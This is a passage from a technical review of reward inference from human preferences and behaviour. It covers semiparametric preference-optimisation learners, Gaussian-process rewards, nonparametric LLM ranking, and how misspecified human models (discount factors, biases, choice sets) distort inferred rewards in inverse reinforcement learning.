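Choices alone cannot determine t. Replacing every t with its cube, and Ψ with a curve that takes the cube root before applying Ψ, leaves every choice probability the same. The same is true of any other increasing transformation of t if Ψ is adjusted to undo it. When each prompt has only two possible responses, the only restriction on these transformations is that swapping the responses must still reverse the sign of t, and the data cannot rule out any that meet it.

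A third response can rule out transformed reward differences, such as their cubes, because differences in reward have to add up. If three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the two smaller differences, 1 and 2, sum to the largest, 3. The cubes of these differences are 1, 8 and 27. Since 1 and 8 sum to 9, not 27, no reward function can produce the cubed differences.

In general, a transformation m is admissible only if

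m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

for all the differences u and v that can occur next to each other. If these cover an interval, the only increasing solutions are m(u) = a·u with a positive a. The choices then determine rewards up to a single scale and a separate constant for each prompt. The budget takes care of the scale. After training, the developer tries different multiples of the learned reward on held-out prompts until the divergence equals κ. This step needs no further human choices, and its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of prompts.

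When the choice curve is unknown, comparisons among one set of three responses are not enough to determine their values. If the values are 0, 1 and 3, the choices show only that the first gap is smaller than the second and the second is smaller than the two combined, so values of 0, 1 and 10 would fit equally well. Kallus's theorem requires that, for every difference u within the model's range and every small v, some prompt has three responses whose successive values differ by u and v, and that annotators have some chance of seeing each of the three pairs. A data set with one comparison per prompt can meet this condition, because the condition concerns the pairs that could have appeared, but the model then has to use evidence from one prompt to estimate values for another.

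When the condition fails, leaving the curve open avoids a wrong ranking but leaves the order of some responses unknown. In the earlier example with four responses, annotators compared only A with C, B with D, and C with D, and the Bradley-Terry model wrongly put B above A. An analyst who leaves the curve open knows only that the gap in value between C and D is the smallest of the three and the gap between B and D is the largest. If the gap between C and D is 1 and the gap between A and C is 2, then a gap of 2.9 between B and D puts A ahead of B by 0.1, while a gap of 3.1 puts B ahead by 0.1. Both possibilities fit the three observed shares perfectly, so the analyst cannot tell whether A or B is better.

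### Three ways to train the policy

Kallus's first learner, PSPO, follows Cosslett. It computes t for every comparison under the current policy, fits the best rising curve, holds that curve fixed while it improves the policy for several steps, and repeats. Kallus proves that the policy converges to the best one as data accumulate, but gives no convergence rate, because profiling can make the loss surface rough.

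OSPO follows Klein and Spady, with local averages in place of the fitted rising curve. It has a stronger guarantee. Up to constants and a term for bad luck, the error of the learned policy is at most

(error from the size of the reward class) + (error of the estimated curve)²

The first term shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n when the reward class is as simple as a linear model, where n is the number of comparisons. For moderately flexible classes the rate is n^(−1/(2+p)), where p measures how quickly the number of distinguishable members grows as the distinctions become finer. With p = 1, cutting the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data. Estimating the curve adds less to the bound. Local averaging has an error of about n^(−1/3), which enters the bound squared, as n^(−2/3). With a million comparisons and all constants equal to 1, the curve would contribute 0.0001 to the bound, while even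 a very simple reward class would contribute at least 0.001.

This guarantee assumes that the true curve's slope exceeds some minimum everywhere, and that any reward function carrying nearly the same information as the true one is nearly proportional to it. After training, OSPO fixes the sign by checking whether the first response is chosen more often when t is larger.

RSPO follows Han. Let tᵢ be the difference in favour of the chosen response in comparison i. Swapping the two responses in comparison j turns it into one where the person chose the second response, with a difference of −tⱼ. A correct ranking puts tᵢ above −tⱼ, so tᵢ + tⱼ should be positive. The exact objective counts how often this happens, and since counts move in jumps, a gradient method cannot optimise them. The practical version minimises

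average over all i and j of log( 1 + exp( −(tᵢ + tⱼ) ) )

This is DPO's loss applied to pairs of comparisons, so a batch of 128 comparisons yields 16,384 terms.

Kallus proves a finite-sample bound for the exact version and warns that it does not cover the practical one. The practical version can still give distorted results when the choice curve is not logistic. If the model could fit every pair separately, the practical loss would be lowest with each t proportional to the log-odds of the choice, as in DPO, and log-odds add up correctly across three responses only if the curve is logistic. The general bound on the policy error is also weak, even when the practical loss is close to its theoretical minimum. An excess loss of ε may allow a policy error of order ε^(1/4), and ε^(1/4) is 0.1 when ε is 0.0001.

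### Tests on simulated preferences

In Kallus's first experiment, each prompt was a list of 20 random numbers and the policy chose among 10 actions. A randomly generated neural network determined the true rewards. The learners trained on 1,000 comparisons, and Kallus averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. The simulated people followed the curve

G(u) = ½ logistic( 4(u − b) ) + ½ logistic( 4(u + b) )

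If people add a bonus of b to the first response half the time and to the second response the other half, the choice curve is logistic at b = 0, but its middle flattens as b rises to 1.5. When the rewards differ by 0.75, people choose the higher-reward response 95% of the time at b = 0 but only 52% of the time at b = 1.5. Even when the rewards differ by 1.5, people with b = 1.5 choose it only 75% of the time.

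With the logistic curve, DPO and the three semiparametric learners achieved similar rewards for the same divergence. As b increased, DPO deteriorated, and the others held up better. The learners had the same architecture as the network that generated the rewards, so they were guaranteed to be able to express the best policy. PSPO and OSPO also started from a policy briefly trained with DPO.

The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, lightly trained on responses from the UltraFeedback data set. The model wrote two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and an existing reward model with 1.7 billion parameters scored them. Kallus scaled the score differences to a variance of 1, then simulated choices with a gentler version of the same curve. The results over four repetitions followed the same pattern as before. The practical version of RSPO was the most stable of the new methods,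 while PSPO and OSPO were noisy.

Kallus recommends reading this experiment qualitatively, which suits its small scale. Training ran for 100 batches of four comparisons, so the gradient steps used only 400 of the 5,000 choices, and the evaluation used 64 prompts. PSPO's fitted curve is a staircase, which provides almost no gradient for training, so Kallus smoothed it and mixed in 5% of a logistic curve. He added the same 5% to OSPO's estimate. Both experiments also used a curve designed to depart from the logistic one. They show that estimating the curve can help when it has a flat middle, but they don't test whether real annotators' curves have one. A normal curve would have hurt DPO's results much less.

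### Using only the sign of a difference

*Sign-SZPO* describes a method for tasks that unfold over time, and the method fits neither a curve nor a reward. The algorithm changes all the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and has the old and changed policies perform the task. It then collects N judgments of which performance was better and takes a majority vote. The parameters move in the random direction if the changed policy wins and in the opposite direction if it loses. A small change improves a policy when it points at least partly in the direction of steepest improvement, so a reliable vote is enough to make the updates point in that direction on average.

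The curve has to rise, pass through one half at zero and have a positive slope there. The paper then proves that, up to constants and logarithms, the remaining slope of the average return is at most

√d × ( √(H/T) + 1 / ( √σ′(0) × N^(1/4) ) + √ε )

Here d is the number of parameters, H the length of the task, T the number of updates, and σ′(0) the slope of the choice curve at zero. The last term depends on how well comparing performances reveals which policy is better on average. If annotators compare batches of D performances, ε is at most about H/√D. Halving either of the last two terms takes 16 times as many votes or performances. Even if the slope of the policy's average reward reaches zero, this only means that no small change would improve the policy, and a much better one may exist.

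The ε term matters when outcomes vary. In Badithela and colleagues' robot example, an erratic policy won most single trials against a steadier, better one, so votes on single trials would shift the parameters towards the worse policy, however many people voted. Comparing averages over large batches would fix this, but Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to average a large batch accurately.

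The experiments used single performances and one vote per update, on two simulated robots in mostly deterministic settings. All algorithms started from a policy that imitated expert data. The table shows average final returns over 50 runs, with simulated preferences that followed either a logistic or a linear curve.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
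|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG (same approach, but inverts a logistic curve) | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model, then optimisation | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

ZPG is the most informative comparison because it differs from Sign-SZPO mainly in estimating the size of each improvement as well as its sign. ZPG did slightly better when the true curve was logistic. Under the linear curve, ZPG's return fell by 22% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by 3% and 2%.

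A wrong curve probably does not explain all the losses in the table. The evolution strategy assumes no curve and keeps whichever policy people prefer, yet it lost 22% on Hopper. The linear preferences may have been less informative there. The reward-model method did so badly under both curves that we can learn little from these tests about how a mismatch affects it.

Sign-SZPO would take a lot of resources to use on language models. The factor √d is about 30,000 for a model with a billion parameters, and every update needs fresh comparisons between the current policy and a modified version of it. Unlike Kallus's learners, it therefore cannot learn from an existing dataset of choices.

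### One reward and one curve for every pair

Estimating the choice curve lets a method fit some kinds of disagreement between people. In the earlier population, half of people valued X, Y and Z at 4, 2 and 0 and the other half were indifferent. The share of people choosing the better response in a pair is therefore ¼ + ½ logistic(difference), where the difference is between the first half's values for the two responses. This curve rises with the difference, so a semiparametric method can match the shares for all three pairs.

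An estimated curve cannot account for differences in how reliably people judge different pairs. In the example with the technical, plain and poor answers, the technical answer narrowly beat the plain one, and the plain one beat the poor one. Any single reward function must therefore score the technical answer highest and the poor one lowest, which makes the gap between those two the largest. But people chose the plain answer over the poor one 90% of the time and the technical answer over the poor one only 69% of the time, and no rising curve predicts a lower percentage for a larger gap in reward.

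Opposed values cause the same problem. In the 55/45 population with the compromise option C, people chose C over A 60% of the time and A over B 52% of the time. The model assumes a single reward function, under which people should choose C over B more than 60% of the time. They did so only 54% of the time, so no single reward function fits their choices.

Maximum score, which follows the majority in each pair, would still rank the technical answer first. But its weaker assumption makes a flexible reward harder to identify. Values of 0, 1 and 3 imply the same majorities as values of 0, 2 and 3, so the method cannot be used to determine which set is correct. Kallus doubts that it can identify much beyond linear rewards, even up to scale.

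### Opening the reward class as well

Estimating the choice curve doesn't help if the class of reward functions is too small. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, no setting of the language model's single parameter ranked the three responses in their true order, and a different curve would not change that.

Gaussian-process reward models take the opposite approach, with an open reward class and, usually, a fixed logistic or normal curve. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the rewards of any finite set of responses have a joint normal distribution. The analyst specifies how strongly the rewards of two responses go together through a function called a kernel, often

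k(x, x′) = τ² exp( −distance(x, x′)² / 2ℓ² )

where x and x′ are numerical descriptions of the responses. The length scale ℓ determines how far evidence about one response carries to others. No formula with a fixed number of weights limits the reward, and with enough comparisons this kernel can approximate any continuous reward function over a bounded range of descriptions. The model also reports how uncertain it is about each response, which helps in deciding what to ask people next.

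The kernel is still an assumption, and it can determine the order of responses that nobody has compared. Suppose the prior mean is 0 and the data have established that two very different answers are worth 1 and 1.5. A new response M lies at distance 1 from the first answer, and a new response N lies at distance 2 from the second. With a length scale of ℓ = 1, the model estimates M at 0.61 and N at 0.20. With ℓ = 3, it estimates M at 0.95 and N at 1.20, so N ranks above M.

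An analyst can estimate ℓ from the choices, but still has to decide which features count towards distance and how smooth the reward should be. Because the kernel is a prior, enough comparisons involving M and N would correct this mistake, but they would not correct one caused by a wrong link function. The time needed for exact computation also grows with the cube of the number of responses, so ten times as many responses take about 1,000 times as long.

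### Bradley-Terry scores without the Bradley-Terry model

An analyst who only needs to rank a fixed list of systems can do so without a reward or a choice curve. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, start from the probability that people prefer one chatbot to another on a given prompt. Any machine-learning method, or a language model acting as a judge, can estimate these probabilities. The analyst then chooses which function of them to use as the ranking score.

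One choice gives the Bradley-Terry scores a meaning even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. For each prompt, it takes the log-odds of every pair and finds the scores r, with a sum of zero, that minimise

sum over pairs of ( log-odds of j over k − (r(j) − r(k)) )²

In the solution, each chatbot's score for a prompt is the sum of its log-odds of beating each of the others, divided by the number of chatbots. Averaging over prompts gives the final scores. These equal the true Bradley-Terry scores if that model holds. Otherwise, they are the model's closest approximation to the unrestricted log-odds, called a projection. Every pair of chatbots counts equally in this projection, unlike in DPO's, so the target does not depend on how the developer collected the data.

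Frauen and colleagues also allow other scores, including the Borda count and rank centrality. Rank centrality scores each option by the share of time a person would spend on it if they kept switching from their current option to another, with probability proportional to how often people prefer the other. The three scores give different results for the technical, plain and poor answers.

| | Bradley-Terry projection | Borda count | Rank centrality |
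|---|---|---|---|
| Technical answer (true value 1.0) | 0.29 | 60% | 41% |
| Plain answer (true value 0.9) | 0.70 | 69% | 37% |
| Poor answer (true value 0) | −0.99 | 21% | 22% |

All three columns come from the same exact probabilities, so more data would not make them agree. Rank centrality gets the order right here, but it isn't guaranteed to recover people's values in general. Dropping the model still leaves an assumption in the choice of score, but that assumption is at least visible.

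Errors in the estimated probabilities don't cancel out when they are converted to scores. If the true share is 98% and the estimates are 97% half the time and 99% the other half, the average share is right but the average log-odds are 4.04 instead of 3.89. Frauen and colleagues add a correction for this bias, which also allows valid confidence intervals when a flexible model or an imperfect judge supplies the probabilities. The method requires every pair of systems to have some chance of being compared on every kind of prompt. It also scores only the systems on the list, whereas a reward model used in training has to score new responses.

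## Whether small errors in the model of human behaviour stay small

When people act over time, the analyst has to assume more than a choice curve. To infer values from how someone drives or plays a game, the analyst also needs to know how far ahead they plan, how much they discount the future and what they expect their actions to lead to. The standard models use a single discount factor γ and correct expectations, although many studies suggest that people discount steeply over the near future and more gently after that. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of behaviour will be free of such errors. If a nearly correct model gives nearly correct rewards, better psychology will steadily improve the inferred values, but otherwise even a very good model could get them badly wrong.

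### A tiny error with a large effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one theorem showing that small errors in the model of human behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and another showing conditions under which they stay small. In both, the error in the model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a person's true policy (the probability of each action in each situation) and the policy that the analyst assumes for someone with the same values. The analyst estimates the reward parameters, θ, by maximum likelihood.

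The pessimistic theorem applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any record of actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, some true policy leads to a squared error in θ of more than half the largest possible. That policy stays within the limit in every situation and for every reward function, and it makes each recorded action the most likely one.

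In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Someone with θ near 0 values low numbers, and someone with θ near 1 values high ones. This person's θ is near 0, but they have an odd attraction to a tiny interval at the very top of the range, where their probability density is a billion times what the analyst assumes. If the interval is a trillionth of the range, they land in it less than once in 1,000 choices, and the divergence between the analyst's model and their behaviour is only about 0.01. But if the one choice the analyst sees falls in that interval, the analyst infers that θ is near 1.

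This construction places the person's quirk exactly where the data happened to fall, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. The recorded number is also the most likely one only in the sense that it has the highest density. The person's next choice would almost certainly fall elsewhere, and a few more choices would correct the estimate.

### A bound on the average error

The optimistic theorem needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Plot the log of an action's probability against the reward parameters. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The theorem then gives

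average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

where the second average covers the situations that the person actually visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

With unlimited data, the assumed model at the true θ fits the person's behaviour worse than a perfect model would, by exactly the divergence. Moving to the best-fitting θ can't improve the fit by more than that. If the best-fitting θ is a distance D from the true θ, the curvature condition makes the true θ fit worse than the best-fitting one by at least cD²/2. D² therefore can't exceed 2/c times the divergence. This argument needs the curvature condition only for the assumed model, which the analyst can inspect, although Hong and colleagues also impose it on the true policy.

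The condition requires that once an action becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises, it never becomes more likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Planning can violate this condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best first move if the reward parameter θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing the person go up then supports two separate ranges of θ, and a slight change in the model of human behaviour can move the estimate from one to the other.

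Even when the condition holds, c may be small. For a Bradley-Terry comparison of two responses that differ by 1 on a single feature, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first. If the model's weights can be large enough to make p 0.99, c is at most 0.01, and a divergence of 0.01 allows a squared error of 2.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results from a wrong discount factor:

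divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ( (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂) )

The bound is proportional to the error in the discount factor, but it can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a divergence of 500. A similar bound applies when people are wrong about what their actions lead to.

### Tests of the bound

Hong and colleagues then measured how the error in the inferred reward depends on the divergence. In their first experiment, simulated people could cross a grid, avoiding lava, to reach a goal worth 3 points, or stop at a closer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The simulated people either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too much, but the analyst inferred the value of the goal assuming they did neither. On all three layouts, the error grew with the divergence, but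 less than proportionally.

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Simulated pilots misjudged their engines' power or had stopped training early, and the results showed the same pattern.

For the third, ten people played a simplified version of the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all ten, then tried assumed models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play in different proportions. The more the assumed model resembled the human policy, the smaller the error in the inferred position of the pad.

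These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy in two ways. First, each involved inferring a single number that could be identified from behaviour, whereas a realistic reward has many parameters, some of which behaviour may leave undetermined. Second, in the human experiment the assumed model moved straight towards the true policy, but a real attempt to improve a model may fix one bias and leave or introduce others.

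### Measuring rewards by how they rank behaviour

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring errors by the distance between reward parameters. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand moves it far from the original but leaves its ranking of all policies unchanged. If the function is instead scaled down to a thousandth, reversing its sign moves it very little but reverses the ranking. They also point out that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, while Hong and colleagues assume that only one does.

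They use a measure called the STARC distance instead, which Joar Skalse and others introduced in 2023. It first removes the differences that don't affect how a reward function ranks policies. One of these is potential shaping, the transformation with an arbitrary function h that Rawat and Rust describe. Another is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Among all the functions that differ from the original only in these ways, the calculation picks the one with the smallest sum of squares and scales it to length 1. If s(R) is the result, then

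STARC distance between R₁ and R₂ = ½ × length of ( s(R₁) − s(R₂) )

The STARC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. An error only in scale therefore gives a distance of 0. A reward function that gives all policies the same value has an s of zero, so its distance from any function that does not is exactly 0.5. If a system optimises the wrong function, the true reward it loses, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance.

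The table shows the smallest distance an analyst can guarantee for every reward function when using a Boltzmann model that is wrong in only one respect.

| What is wrong with the model | Best guarantee on the STARC distance |
|---|---|
| Rationality constant, by any amount | 0 |
| Discount factor, by any amount | No better than 0.5 |
| What actions lead to, by any amount | No better than 0.5 |
| Any small change in the person's policy | No better than 1 |

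An analyst could guarantee a distance of 0.5 by ignoring the data and reporting that the person is indifferent to everything. If the discount factor is wrong by an arbitrarily small amount, inferring preferences from the data gives no better guarantee.

The first row comes from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023). The wrong constant must be the same in every situation, unlike the constants of the careful and hurried annotators, whose choices led to a wrong ranking. The paper also proves that this is the only kind of error with which a Boltzmann model still ranks all policies correctly. If only the best policies have to be right, the model works for any behaviour in which people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often.

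### A wrong discount factor in three places

A small example in the style of Skalse and Abate shows where the second row comes from. A person can travel from start to end directly or through an intermediate stop. The direct route is worth 0. The person discounts the second step of the detour by a factor of γ = 0.90, but the analyst assumes 0.95.

| | First step of detour | Second step of detour | Value of detour at 0.90 | Value of detour at 0.95 |
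|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward 2 | 91 | −100 | 1 | −4 |

Reward 1 describes a small pleasure with no consequences, and Reward 2 a large pleasure followed by a larger loss. The two rewards differ by potential shaping with a factor of 0.90 and h = 100 in the middle, which adds 0.90 × 100 = 90 to the first step and subtracts 100 from the second. The detour is worth 1 to this short-sighted person under both rewards, so with a rationality constant of 1 the person takes it 73% of the time.

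The analyst must therefore infer the same reward function in both cases. But at 0.95, the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, which puts them a distance of 1 apart, so any reward the analyst infers is at least 0.5 from one of them. The inferred detour must be worth 1 at 0.95 to match the observed 73%, so the analyst is right about Reward 1 and completely wrong about Reward 2.

The guarantee would still fail if the result were judged by the person's own factor. If Reward 1 is the true one, the analyst can also fit the behaviour with a reward of −94 for the first step and 100 for the second. The detour is then worth 1 at a factor of 0.95 and −4 at 0.90. This mistake would stay hidden while a system planned with a factor of 0.95 in the same three places, because the fitted reward reproduces the person's choices there.

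Even when the two discount factors are closer together, the same rewards can have a positive total value under one and a negative total value under the other. If the person's factor is 0.949 instead of 0.90, a reward of 1,899 followed by one of −2,000 is worth 1 to the person and −1 at 0.95. Limiting the size of rewards doesn't prevent this by itself, since dividing all the rewards by 1,000 leaves every ranking unchanged.

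An analyst who is wrong about where actions lead can run into the same problem. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal probability, but the analyst assumes probabilities of 40% and 60%. A reward of 1 in both places has the same true expected value as a reward of 21 in the first and −19 in the second. With the analyst's probabilities, the second pair of rewards has an expected value of −3 instead of 1.

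The result on small changes in policy is less alarming. If a detour is worth 0.01, people take it 50.25% of the time, and if it is worth −0.01, they take it 49.75% of the time. The behaviour is almost identical but the rankings are opposite, so the STARC distance is 1. People with these values hardly care which route they take, but the distance doesn't reflect this because it removes scale. Skalse and Abate agree that rewards so close to zero are not much of a concern, but add that excluding them doesn't restore the guarantee, since potential shaping can make the individual rewards large without making the choice of policy matter any more.

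### How both results can be right

In the three-place example, Rewards 1 and 2 fit the person's behaviour equally well, as do all the rewards on the line between them. The likelihood is constant along that line, so c is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound is infinite. Their condition excludes the cases that Skalse and Abate use to show that a wrong discount factor is dangerous.

The two results can also hold for the same person. Suppose the analyst knows that the second step has a reward of −100 and only has to infer the reward for the first. Under Reward 2, the analyst infers 96 instead of 91, because 96 − 95 = 1. The error of 5 equals the gap between the discount factors, 0.05, times the size of the later reward, 100, so it shrinks smoothly as the gap narrows. But at a discount factor of 0.95, the inferred ranking is still wrong.

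For this reward, the ranking becomes correct once the person's discount factor rises above 0.91, because the person then starts to avoid the detour most of the time. For any one reward of this kind, a small enough gap between the assumed and actual discount factors is harmless. But however small the gap, some other reward gives the wrong ranking. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2023 that nearly correct discount factors would give similar rankings. That may well be true of most rewards, but their later theorem shows that it isn't true of all of them.

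### Restrictions that would restore a guarantee

An analyst can restore a guarantee by ruling out in advance the reward functions that cause problems. The simplest case that Skalse and Abate give is a reward for only one kind of step, such as reaching a goal, though few human values are that simple. With such a reward, the discount factor has no effect on which policies are best, so a wrong discount factor does no harm.

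Economists often fix the reward of one action in every situation. For example, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) suggests setting the reward of an outside option to zero. The inferred ranking can still be wrong, as the example with a known cost of 100 shows. To rule this out, the analyst also needs to know that later rewards are not too large compared with the differences between options. In the three-place example, if the known second step is worth at most 10 either way and the two routes differ in value by at least 1, a gap of 0.05 shifts the comparison by at most 0.5 and can't reverse it.

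Better data can replace some of these assumptions. If the person also had to choose between continuing and stopping in the middle, that choice would help separate the pleasure from the later harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing which environments to observe a person in. The method first uses each environment in turn, then picks whichever is most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the paper's tests, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments.

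Their guarantee also allows for a person who doesn't follow the assumed policy, for example because the rationality constant is wrong. The additional error is then proportional to how far the person falls short of the best policy. This result is much closer to Hong and colleagues' conclusion than to Skalse and Abate's, but it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the analyst knows the effects of actions in each environment.

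Skalse and Abate show that a guarantee can also be probabilistic. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the true reward belongs to some class of simple functions, that the learner always picks from this class when it can, and that the model is robust to the error for every function in the class. The inferred reward is then close to the true one with at least 95% probability. As with any restriction on the reward class, the guarantee applies only to people whose values are in the class.

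### People with known biases

Experiments can test how much harm ordinary biases do. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with several such biases, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism, an illusion of control over random events, and a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment. They created each bias by changing one part of the equation for planning ahead. In 20 small random environments, a learner then computed the exact posterior probability of each of 64 possible reward functions.

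When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, with a constant of 10, it could end up giving the true reward less probability than it had before seeing any behaviour, so it would have done better to ignore the person. In one example, a grid contains a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. A person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to the small reward because they don't consider the larger one. The learner assumes they considered both, and infers that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the distant one.

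Part of this damage probably comes from the high constant. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating reliability is harmful. The measure of success here is also the log of the probability the learner gives to the true reward, which heavily penalises a learner that puts high probability on a wrong one.

In many cases, a learner that knew the type of a person's bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, such as a low discount factor for a person who stopped planning after a fixed number of steps. This supports the hope that better models of human behaviour lead to better inferred rewards.

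Biased behaviour can even be more informative than rational behaviour if the learner models it correctly. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way whatever their values. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead pulled out to overtake if they cared enough about speed. With four possible reward functions, a learner with the correct model typically gave the true one a probability of 50% after observing the short-sighted drivers, but 25% after observing those who planned further ahead, which is no better than guessing.

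### Options the person never considered

An analyst can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

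The researchers simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids with patches of lava. They then compared a robot given the correct set of routes the person had considered with one given the wrong set. The table shows how much less true reward the second robot earned than the first, averaged over 24 cases of each type. A negative number means that the second robot earned more.

| Robot's assumed set of routes | Did the person consider the best route? | Average loss |
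|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the true set | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger than the true set | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger than the true set | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove that they must. If the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping the true and assumed sets turns a loss into an equal gain, so the average loss is zero if each set is equally likely to be the true one. In real life the sets probably aren't equally likely, since people often overlook options that an analyst can list.

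In the last row, the worst single loss was 24.7. The robot can then come to believe the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person who dislikes lava knows only two routes, which cross 8 and 9 squares of it, and chooses the first. The robot wrongly assumes that the alternatives crossed 1 and 2 squares. If each square is worth either −1 or +1 and β is 1, the robot calculates that the choice is about 1,500 times as likely from someone who likes lava as from someone who dislikes it. With the correct set of routes, it would calculate that the choice is 2.7 times as likely from someone who dislikes lava.

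Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic mistake, in which people considered only routes that ended at the goal. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so these people demonstrated a long route through lava instead, and the robot learned a poor reward. The researchers suggest that a robot should assume people are choosing from a large set of options, since this makes the worst type of error less likely.

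All of this is consistent with Hong and colleagues' bound. The error in the lava example sounds minor, but the divergence is large because the robot's model gives a probability below 0.1% to a choice that the person makes 73% of the time. The divergence is also large when a learner treats a short-sighted person as almost perfectly rational. Mistakes that are easy to make can therefore be large by the measure the bound uses.

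### An experiment on how common the failures are

Recent work mostly tries to avoid these problems. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that a person's policy stays the same while the analyst observes it. By contrast, each unskilled pilot that Hong and colleagues simulated was fixed at one stage of training. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes inference from behaviour as highly brittle when the model of human behaviour is wrong, and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards so that a system can learn directly how to infer rewards from behaviour.

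Tasks with known rewards would also allow a better test. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody can observe a real person's reward function, and inferring it relies on the assumptions under test. Researchers could instead pay people according to many reward functions, including pairs like Rewards 1 and 2 that a short-sighted person would treat alike. A fixed chance of the game ending after each step would act as a known discount factor. The researchers would fit a series of increasingly accurate models of behaviour, infer all the rewards with each one, and use the inferred rewards to plan in new environments.

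If the loss of true reward falls steadily for almost every reward function as the models of human behaviour improve, small errors in those models usually cause only small losses. If a substantial share of the functions still produce large losses even when the models predict behaviour almost perfectly, the worst cases matter in practice. The answer would depend on which reward functions the researchers included, so they would need evidence of how often people's real values involve large rewards that nearly cancel out, as in a temptation with a delayed harm.

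## Whether errors of scale matter once a reward is optimised

The STARC distance treats a reward function and any positive multiple of it as identical, because they rank all policies in the same order. That is a sensible standard for a system that adopts the top-ranked policy. But developers of language models usually trade reward against a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, and the scale of the reward determines how much divergence is worth the penalty.

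### The policy that maximises penalised reward

For a single prompt, let π_ref(y) be the probability of response y under the reference policy. The developer looks for new probabilities π(y) that maximise

sum over y of π(y) r(y) − λ × sum over y of π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy, and λ is called the temperature. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total, so r(y) − λ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) must be the same for every response. Solving for π(y) gives the formula from which DPO works backwards:

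π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / λ ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding a constant to every reward changes only Z. Multiplying every reward by a constant does change the policy, unless the developer multiplies λ by the same constant.

Suppose the reference policy produces three responses equally often, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Rewards used | Temperature λ | First response | Second response | Third response |
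|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (true) | 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 19% | 31% | 51% |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 0, 1, 4 | 1 | 2% | 5% | 94% |
| 0, 1, 4 | 2.5 | 13% | 20% | 67% |

A developer can correct an error in the scale of the rewards by tuning the temperature, but not an error in their spacing. Halving the rewards makes the policy favour high-reward responses too weakly, and halving the temperature restores the original policy exactly. No temperature restores it when the rewards are 0, 1 and 4. A temperature of 2.5 gives the third response its correct share, but the first response then appears too often and the second too rarely.

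The spacing error does little harm in this example. If the developer adjusts the temperature until the divergence equals that of the correct policy, the average true reward is 1.56 instead of 1.58.

### A scale error at a fixed temperature

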